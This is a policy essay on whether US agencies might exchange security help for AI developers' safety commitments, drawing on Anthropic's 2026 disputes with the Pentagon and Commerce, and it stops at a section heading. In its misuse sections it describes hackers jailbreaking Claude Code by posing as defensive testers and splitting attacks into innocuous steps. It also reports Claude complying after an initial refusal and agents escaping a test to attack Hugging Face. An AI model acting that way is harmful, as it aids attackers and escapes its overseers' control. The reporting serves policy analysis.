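During the COVID-19 pandemic, foreign intelligence services targeted vaccine research, and US agencies had to decide whom to protect. The government funded much of this research through Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop, make and distribute vaccines quickly. The NSA gave the programme threat intelligence, security assessments and basic guidance, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases Cybersecurity Year in Review*. Nextgov's *NSA Cyber Directorate Touts Election, Pandemic Security Work in 2020 Review* (2021) quotes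 Anne Neuberger, the agency's director of cybersecurity, as saying the NSA had "surged rapidly" to protect networks used in vaccine development.

CISA worked from a list of the programme's 30 main participants. "Anyone on that list was obviously prioritized," said Josh Corman, who worked on the agency's pandemic response, in The Verge Today's *Covid vaccine cybersecurity cisa task force*. Many vaccines depend on small suppliers as well as famous drug companies, and the list did not include every business involved in developing, making and distributing them.

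Businesses outside the list could at least read the public warnings. In May 2020 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security accused Chinese hackers of targeting vaccine research, according to the Washington Examiner's *UK says Russian hackers attacked COVID-19 vaccine research firms*. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* that a Russian group, almost certainly part of Russian intelligence, had targeted organisations in Canada, the United States and Britain. The NSA agreed that the group was responsible, and CISA endorsed the centre's technical advice. A vaccine developer that had never taken American money could follow that advice the same day.

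It is less clear whether such a company could also get the closer help. Pfizer, for example, turned down US money to develop its vaccine but agreed in July 2020 to sell the government 100 million doses. Corman's account does not show whether a company in Pfizer's position was on the list, or how long a company with neither a grant nor an order had to wait for help.

The agencies apparently gave priority to the vaccine programme's main participants and published warnings for everyone. An AI agency could likewise offer vetting and attack exercises first to cooperating developers while still warning the others about hackers. But companies got onto the vaccine list through their part in supplying vaccines, not as a reward for safety commitments, and the accounts do not describe any company losing protection for rejecting the government's terms. Leaving out a vital manufacturer would have endangered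 the programme that the protection was meant to serve.

### Testing classified systems with Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic openly refused to lift its limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by naming the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. This finding restricts the government's use of the supplier's products. The White House also ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools.

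In April, after those decisions, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Defense One reported that several intelligence agencies were immediately interested. A person familiar with their thinking said they wanted secure code and wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks.

The agencies later tested some of their most secret systems with the model. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press in June that Anthropic had worked with the agencies through Project Glasswing and that Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit those weaknesses in that time.

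Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Breaking into a system is much more serious than finding a flaw in it. Warner's account was secondhand, the official spoke anonymously, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's more limited claim is safer to rely on.

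Even that claim suggests that the government had trouble doing without a company it was punishing. If the NSA took part in the tests, as Warner's account suggests, an agency inside the Pentagon was working with a supplier that the Pentagon had listed as a risk. Anthropic kept helping the government while fighting it in court. In June, the exceptions in NSPM-11 left room for similar arrangements with companies that lose their contracts.

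The tests also gave the agencies a selfish reason to protect the company. A foreign service that stole Mythos would have a tool that had quickly found flaws in classified American systems. In the earlier calculation, this increases the harm a theft would do to the country, and so the harm of refusing to help Anthropic. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument to Defense One in April. She said the government should "make amends with Anthropic" and help it and its Glasswing partners prevent Chinese theft of their models.

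But in the tests, Anthropic helped the agencies find weaknesses in the government's systems. Nothing in the Associated Press report indicates that the agencies vetted Anthropic's engineers, tested the company's own network or warned it about foreign hackers. They could have used its model every day without giving it any security help. Siskind's appeal suggests that she thought the agencies were doing too little.

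The agencies may also be less dependent on Anthropic than the tests suggest. In June, more than 100 cyber security experts and executives protested against the restrictions on Anthropic's models, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they were right, the agencies could have done much of the same work with another company's model. Anthropic would then have less bargaining power, although a stolen copy of Mythos would be just as dangerous.

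### Refusal by delay or silence

Supporters of an exchange can reply that governments do refuse help, but in ways outsiders would not see. Without announcing that it has cut a developer off, an agency can answer a request late, deal with the company's job applicants last or fail to pass on a warning.

The FBI did not tell many American officials and others that hackers had tried to break into their personal email, according to Associated Press (2017). The hackers were from Fancy Bear, a group that works for the Russian government according to US intelligence agencies. Reporters interviewed almost 80 of the Americans targeted and found only two who had heard about it from the FBI. Those who had not been told included a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Three people familiar with the matter said the bureau had known the details for more than a year.

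A senior FBI official blamed the number of attacks, saying agents were "triaging to the best of our ability". That explanation is plausible, since the hackers had targeted about 4,700 accounts around the world. Many of the people who heard nothing had held senior government posts, so the bureau had no obvious reason to punish them. The public found out only because a security company, Secureworks, had its own list of the targets, which the reporters obtained. Without that list, each person could have assumed that the hackers had not targeted them.

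The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that even the FBI could not tell whether it had warned every victim of a cyberattack. Its tracking database held 20,803 notifications by December 2017, but at least 61 were dated before anyone had observed the attack. Of 31 agents the auditors interviewed, 29 did not use the category that was supposed to send a notification to the database automatically. In one large national security case, the database was missing 66% of the notifications the auditors checked. An official who deliberately skipped a warning could easily blame the omission on such a system.

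The auditors also heard from 14 organisations that had received warnings, and seven said at least one had come too late or with too little detail to be much use. One company learned of a break-in nine months after it happened. It had trouble finding records from that far back and had to pay an outside firm to deal with the damage. Agents said much of the delay came from having to get secret information cleared for release.

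These late warnings do not look like punishment, because 13 of the 14 organisations said they voluntarily shared information with the FBI. Even cooperative organisations often got poor service, so a developer that refused safety tests and then received a late warning couldn't tell whether the agency was punishing it or was just slow.

An official can also help one company more than another by varying what a warning says. Agents told the auditors that a useful warning gives the internet addresses involved, the dates, enough about the attack for the victim to search its own records, and an unclassified tear line. But the FBI's policy guide did not set a minimum for what a warning must contain. An agent could tell a cooperating developer which server to check and tell an uncooperative one only that hackers were interested in it, and both would count as notifications. The auditors recommended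 a minimum standard. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General now lists that recommendation as "Resolved", meaning that the FBI has agreed on a remedy but may not have completed it.

A developer may also get worse help because it has little contact with the FBI. The auditors heard that company officials are more likely to take a call from an agent they already know, and in one case the FBI had contacted the wrong person. An FBI warning would probably reach the right engineer sooner at a developer that meets its local agents every month than at one that avoids them, even if the FBI treated both fairly.

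The FBI has reason to stay on good terms with hacking victims because it often asks them for network records and for permission to watch the hackers on their systems. One agent told the auditors that he avoided registering organisations as victims because the bureau would then send them a letter about their rights, which he feared might upset fragile monitoring agreements. An agency that depends on such permission risks losing useful intelligence if it refuses to help a developer.

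EPIC, the group that had sued the NSA over Google, obtained the FBI's notification procedures through another lawsuit. The bureau blacked out its test for deciding whether to warn a victim and its rules on approving or postponing a warning, according to EPIC (2017). So outsiders can't check whether a particular decision followed the rules. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can ask for more information, but they would have to compare how agencies treated cooperative and uncooperative companies, which the 2019 audit did not do.

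So agencies may well sometimes refuse help in secret. Secrecy protects officials from criticism, but it doesn't reduce the damage if a thief gets in. A secret refusal is also a poor way to change a developer's mind, because the developer may never learn that an agency withheld a warning. To make the developer reconsider, an official would have to hint that help depended on the commitments, and the developer could then complain to Congress or the press.

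Slow vetting avoids part of that problem. A developer whose applicants wait ten months while a rival's wait two can see that something is wrong and may guess why. If it complains, the agency can blame a shortage of staff. But the delay gives other developers no reason to accept the government's conditions if they never hear about it or if they believe the excuse.

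## What developers' threat reports give them in bargaining with governments

An agency that refuses to help a developer risks losing the information the developer shares about threats. People who work for foreign states use commercial AI models to hack, spy and design weapons, and the developer can look up what they typed. Anthropic publishes some of what it finds, and OpenAI and Google issue regular reports. If agencies want this information badly enough, a developer might be able to trade it for security help without accepting any safety commitment.

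### What a developer can see

A developer knows which accounts a group uses, how it pays, where it connects from and what it asks the model to do. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. They test-fired the rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to infer the details of such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

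The developer may also see a plan before anyone else. A social media company usually finds a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic can sometimes see the operators choosing targets and drafting the posts.

Developers can detect some misuse only by comparing many accounts. One prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting answers to train another model. For a study of hacking, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A security agency would struggle to assemble a similar collection from intercepted traffic.

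But Anthropic can't see what its users run on their own machines. The Yemeni engineers had already built a simulation kit that worked offline. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, which runs it on local computers, so banning his account did not stop it. Anthropic also needed a tip from outside investigators to find a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A developer that lets anyone download its models' weights sees even less of how they are used, so it has little to offer an agency.

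Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls the leading developers "unlikely intelligence agencies in their own right". He also describes researchers with a state-backed grant who wanted to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily or evade immune defences. Claude blocked their most sensitive requests, but the platform they were using sent those requests to a rival developer's model instead. No single developer could trace the whole case, so an agency would have to ask the rival how its model responded.

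### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an account of the operation. The hackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

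The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, then used the result of one task to set the next. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers still had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

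Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic could see much of the list of targets, while a victim that found traces of a break-in on its own network would not have known who else was targeted.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had been calling attention to distillation for about a year when it also accused Chinese companies of it in early 2026. Google published a tracker of such attempts.

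Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies mainly through internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

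Anthropic responded by building software to recognise the pattern, tightening checks on the types of account the copiers most often exploited, and sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. The copying continued, and in September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, though the periods it measured vary too much for a direct comparison.

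| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not listed | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not listed | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not listed | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
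| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not listed | No total |

When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. As a result, Anthropic received data that foreign officials never meant an American company to see. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another user's requests contained working login details for a Russian government database. An intelligence agency would normally have to break into a network or recruit someone to get material like this.

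### Iranian and Chinese users in the September report

Anthropic published that report on 10 September 2026, covering activity it had disrupted since December 2025. An Iran-linked user had compiled handbooks for targeting US Navy ships, using commercial satellite imagery, ships' transponder signals and photo captions that named personnel. The user also researched weaknesses in shipboard communications equipment. Anthropic banned the account and gave the information to government authorities. It also removed three accounts linked to Iranian propaganda organisations and sent indicators from those campaigns to technology and research partners, according to The Indian Express' *How Iran-linked users put Claude AI to work tracking US Navy warships*.

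In a separate case, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The other built a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-time tool and harvested people's identities from social networks.

The Chinese users ranged from students to state security offices. A group probably based in Changsha, including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A researcher with links to Chinese military institutes built software for choosing which air defences to jam or attack first, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic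 banned the accounts in each case. American planners might learn from the Taiwan files what at least one Chinese defence researcher considered most worth attacking.

### From the disclosures to NSPM-11

After Anthropic's February disclosure, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in its memo of 23 April. Around the end of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Anews, citing Axios. The briefings covered the companies' new models and what these meant for cyber security, and the White House memo also came up. NSPM-11 followed on 5 June, with its clause on "malicious distillation attacks".

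The briefings cannot have prompted the memo, because the participants were already discussing it. The briefings did come before NSPM-11, but they were for congressional staff, who do not write presidential memoranda, and the published account does not connect them with the clause on distillation.

Anthropic's February disclosure is a more plausible influence. It gave officials public figures to cite, and its opening sentence had used the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns". This is weak evidence of influence, because the phrase is common and officials had other reasons to act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) described the disclosure, on the day it came out, as adding to growing American concern about Chinese companies. OpenAI had already been complaining for a year, and the government may have had its own intelligence. The developers probably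 helped make distillation a priority, but the public record doesn't show how much difference they made.

Anthropic got no special reward for it, since the partnerships were open to any willing company, including competitors that had disclosed nothing.

### What a developer can still offer

Once a developer publishes a finding, any government agency can use it without giving anything in return. The developer can then bargain only with the details it left out, earlier access to findings, and the chance to ask it for more information.

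The details a developer leaves out of a public threat report may be more useful to a government than the report itself. In February, Anthropic said publicly that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, but it did not name them. A government agency could compare the names with its own files and perhaps find that one researcher also worked for a military institute.

Speed matters most when someone is in danger. A navy whose ships are being tracked, for example, needs to hear about it that week, but the September report described some operations that Anthropic had disrupted as early as the previous December.

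Officials with continued access to a developer can ask it follow-up questions. For example, if the FBI learns a foreign intelligence officer's email address, the developer could check whether he has an account, find others that share his payment card, and explain what their owners have been working on. An agency might also ask the developer to leave the accounts open for two weeks so that the agency can identify the rest of the group. Anthropic usually bans such accounts, which protects potential victims but stops it from seeing what the group does next. Leaving them open could help an agency a lot, but it is a serious risk for the developer, which would be knowingly serving a spy who might harm somebody in the meantime.

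In return, the agency could tell the developer who its users are. Anthropic had only low confidence that the person targeting Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it could not tie a Chinese anti-torpedo project to any specific organisation. Officials might recognise a name or internal project code at once, and the developer could then look for the organisation's other accounts.

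Trading threat reports for security help would suit both sides, but it could weaken the case for using that help to obtain safety commitments. An intelligence agency may value a developer's reports more than outside tests of its models. If the agency runs the partnership, it may accept the reports and never ask for the tests. A government that wants both would have to make the tests a condition from the start. Large developers would also have an advantage, since a company with millions of users is more likely to have foreign spies among them than a small one.

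A developer would find it hard to threaten to withhold urgent warnings. Ceder (2026) points out in *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* that the US military had cut its ties with Anthropic. The company still reported the naval case to the government. If it had withheld the information to get better treatment and an American ship had then been attacked, it could have faced public outrage and an investigation. Officials can also get a court order for records once they know what to ask for.

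Like the agency, the developer cannot easily refuse to pass on an urgent warning, but it can be slow with everything else. A developer that resents the government might take three weeks instead of three hours to answer a routine question, or send a list of accounts without explaining what they show.

### How far to trust the reports

A government that gives help in exchange for information wants to know whether the information is true. After the September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint fits the 2025 account of GTG-1002 quite well, because Anthropic gave no hostile internet addresses, malicious files or other technical traces that a defender could look for, and did not explain how it knew that a state was behind the group.

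Anthropic admitted that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude and that the model had made up some of their results. Its September report gave more evidence, including attackers' internet addresses and domains. The report also included snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Outside sources support some of the cases. Microsoft had described one Russian group's method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi in July, and the investigators who tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation independently confirmed who was involved.

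In most cases, though, the proof of who used the accounts is in records that outsiders can't inspect. Publishing those records would expose personal data and show spies how Anthropic had caught them. It would also leave Anthropic with less private information to offer an agency. A classified partnership could partly solve the problem by letting officials check the evidence in private, but the public would then have to trust the officials as well as Anthropic.

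Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the threat it describes, because it competes with DeepSeek and the other two Chinese laboratories. In its February disclosure, it argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, and claimed that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its numbers don't establish this, since DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in February, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. Anthropic answered in September that its own research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than the copiers had collected.

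Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models. It objects to copying without permission, in secret and on a huge scale, usually through fake accounts and sometimes with stolen payment cards. This distinction is reasonable, and the fake accounts are easier to condemn than the copying.

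The September report contains some advertising. Anthropic stressed that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved its newest and most capable models. But it also published details that hurt its reputation, which a company interested only in selling its product would probably have left out. Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent in China, then produced one naming ten private citizens for police "control" when the user asked again. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

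The choice of countries is another reason for doubt, because a developer that wants help from American agencies has a motive to look hardest for misuse by America's adversaries. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China, so a Chinese arms engineer breaks its rules just by opening an account, whereas the US military used to be a customer. Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable and new, not typical, so they are not a sound basis for judging which countries misuse AI most.

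Even so, Anthropic also reported on cases that did not involve Washington's enemies, including propaganda operations from Turkey, the Gulf and a French advertising agency, and the surveillance system in Mali. It said it had found no evidence that a government directed the French agency. These cases make it less likely that Anthropic was deliberately flattering Washington, but they can't show what it investigated and chose not to publish.

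### If reporting becomes compulsory

On 12 November 2026, members of Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share information about cyber security. CNA, citing a statement from an administration spokesperson, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the task force's vice chair, described progress on the standards. The members also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but CNA's report mentions no legal duty for either developers or these businesses.

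The pressure for reporting comes largely from the developers' own accidents. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that summer and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. A rule written for such accidents might not cover a foreign spy who misuses a model that is working normally.

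If Congress went further and required every developer to report state-backed misuse within 72 hours of identifying it, developers could no longer bargain with the basic facts. Anthropic would have had to report the Iranian naval case, and a developer that had refused every safety test would have had to report a similar one. The government would not owe either of them a briefing in return. Developers could still offer to answer follow-up questions, keep an account open or lend the agency their analysts.

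Compulsory reporting would help developers in some ways, because a company could tell foreign customers that the law left it no choice, and its competitors would have to report too. But the company's lawyers might cut each report to the legal minimum, whereas under voluntary reporting an engineer on good terms with an agency would have added useful guesses.

Such a law could also discourage developers from investigating their users. Anthropic found most of these cases because it pays a team to do that. A developer that had to report only what it found could avoid the paperwork and embarrassment by investigating less. Congress could require monitoring too, but companies would then have to search their customers' conversations on the government's behalf, which would give foreign customers a much stronger reason to leave.

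## Which conditions can be attached to the help and relied on

A government can ask for much more than threat reports in return for security help. It might want a developer to guard its weights better, let officials test its models, or limit what it builds. Officials can check some of these conditions far more easily than others, and a developer may refuse some almost regardless of what it would lose. In 2026, for example, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts because it would not let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.

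### Six possible conditions

| Condition | Connection with the help | How easily an agency can check | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Very close: a leak would expose the agency's sources | Fairly easily, with outside assessors and mock attacks | Money and slower research |
| Incident reporting | Close: reports improve the next warning | Poorly: it sees only what the developer finds and admits | Embarrassment and legal risk |
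| Staff vetting | Very close for people who see secrets, looser for others | Easily: it compares access lists with the names it has checked | Delays and lost recruits |
| Model access for testing | Loose | Easily for released models, poorly for internal ones | Staff time and the risk of a leak |
| Limits on development | Very loose | Easily for a delayed release, poorly for a secret training run | Possibly its lead over competitors |
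| Government freedom to use the product | None | Easily: it reads the contract | Its principles, and perhaps staff and customers |

A threat to withhold help is believable when the condition is closely connected to the help. An agency that withholds briefings until a company has secured its network is protecting its own sources, so the company has no reason to think it is bluffing. But an agency gains nothing by withholding a spy's name from a company that won't cap the size of its next model, so the company has reason to doubt that the agency would do it.

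Officials can tie testing more closely to the help by using the results to decide which developers need protection most. If tests show that a model can hack into power stations, its developer has a stronger claim to vetting and attack exercises than the developer of a less capable model. A limit on development can also serve a security purpose. For example, a developer could promise not to train a stronger model until its data centre can resist a capable spy service.

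Vetting is unusual because developers want it as a service and an agency might also impose it as a condition. A developer that submits its engineers' names for checks is meeting the condition and receiving its reward at the same time. It could still object if the agency insisted on vetting people who will never have access to secrets or model weights.

### Security rules for defence suppliers

The Pentagon already makes companies meet security conditions to win some contracts. In November 2025 it began writing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification scheme into its contracts. A supplier that handles sensitive but unclassified military information has to meet 110 requirements, such as encrypting files and restricting who can open them. Depending on the contract, it assesses itself or pays an approved outside assessor every three years. For the most sensitive programmes, suppliers must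 meet 24 more requirements, which government assessors check.

A supplier that narrowly fails can get a conditional pass and 180 days to fix the faults. A senior manager must confirm every year that the company still complies, and a knowingly false claim can cost it three times the government's loss. Under a separate rule, suppliers must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days.

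An agency could borrow much of this scheme for security help. Companies can read the requirements before they sign, an outsider can check compliance, and a company with a fixable fault gets time to fix it. But the scheme protects the Pentagon's information, not the supplier's. A developer could meet all 110 requirements on the network that holds its military documents and still keep its model weights on a much less secure one, so conditions for security help would have to name the systems that hold the weights.

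The reward also differs, because a company that fails the assessment can lose a contract, which costs it money but doesn't weaken its security, whereas a developer that fails and loses an agency's help may become less secure.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over how freely the government could use Claude. Relations had been good before then. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so its investors at the time evidently did not disqualify it from classified work. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

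In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

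Pentagon officials thought that commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The military's worry is reasonable, since an officer in combat can't wait for a company's approval. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump.

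On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept, and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

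### The court rulings in California and Washington

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By August the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin held that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence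 contractors from dealing with it. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. It did not want judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that, under the Act, a company "manipulates" its product when it trains a model not to do certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the case depended "on what Anthropic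 does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the Act as covering only hostile or deceptive manipulation and warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. According to the National Law Review article, for example, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could now count as a supply-chain risk.

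Both rulings can stand because the two courts interpreted different laws. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Contractors are unsure how far the ban reaches. For example, a supplier whose accounting software runs on Claude may not know whether that software counts as defence work. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

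Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The two sides had apparently not settled by then.

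### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic's next clash was with the Commerce Department. The export order of 12 June covered only foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

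The government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In late June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

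In a letter quoted in Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. The company would look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including those for future models. Anthropic also said it would let officials evaluate models before release and devote resources to joint safety research, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

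So within 18 days the government got several commitments that it might have sought in return for security help, and the public accounts don't mention any such help. Anthropic already favoured some of this work, so the order may not have caused all of it. But a government that can take a company's best products off the market has less need to offer briefings.

Anthropic gave way in June but not in February, probably because the situations were so different. The June export order was legally binding and shut down the company's most advanced products worldwide. In February, Anthropic could lawfully refuse the Pentagon's contract terms and keep selling to almost everyone else, and its reported valuation later passed $900 billion. The offer of security help is more like the Pentagon's contract, since a developer can turn it down and stay in business. The offer is therefore unlikely to persuade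 a company to make a concession that goes against its stated purpose.

Neither episode concerned threat briefings. Officials do not appear to have offered Anthropic intelligence or vetting in return for dropping its limits, or to have threatened to stop warning it about spies. The government used its power over purchases and exports, which may not predict how the NSA would treat a partner. But a developer can't be sure that one agency's goodwill will protect it from another department. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

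### Promises that neither side can enforce

Exchanging help for commitments is harder because one side usually has to go first. If the developer does, it risks losing further help, because NSPM-11 gives it no right to sue for more.

Suppose that a developer values the help at $50 million a year, and an agency asks it to build an isolated facility costing $100 million. The first year of help is certain, but at the end of every year there is a chance *p* that the help stops for good. On average it then lasts 1/*p* years:

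Expected value of the help = $50 million × 1/*p*

If the help has a 25% chance of ending each year, it lasts four years on average and is worth $200 million, which is more than the facility costs. If the chance is 60%, the help is worth about $83 million, and the developer should refuse. The developer breaks even at 50%. These figures are invented, but government help can end quickly. Biden's memorandum offering assistance lasted less than 20 months.

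The agency takes a different risk if it helps before the developer cooperates. Suppose it explains how a foreign service breaks into networks, and the developer then cancels a promised model test. Officials can withhold further briefings, but they cannot take back what the company has already learned. A non-disclosure agreement bars the company from sharing the information, but not from using it to improve its own defences. Likewise, a developer that lets officials test an unreleased model cannot take back what they learn about its weaknesses.

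Both sides can limit their losses by exchanging a little at a time. An agency might vet 50 engineers, receive one model for testing, then vet the next 50. A developer that cheats to avoid a $5 million test would lose many more years of help, so it has good reason to comply as long as it expects the help to continue. This doesn't work for things that can't be divided, such as an agency's urgent warning about a theft planned for the weekend, or a developer's secure data centre, a tenth of which wouldn't provide a tenth of the protection.

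### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

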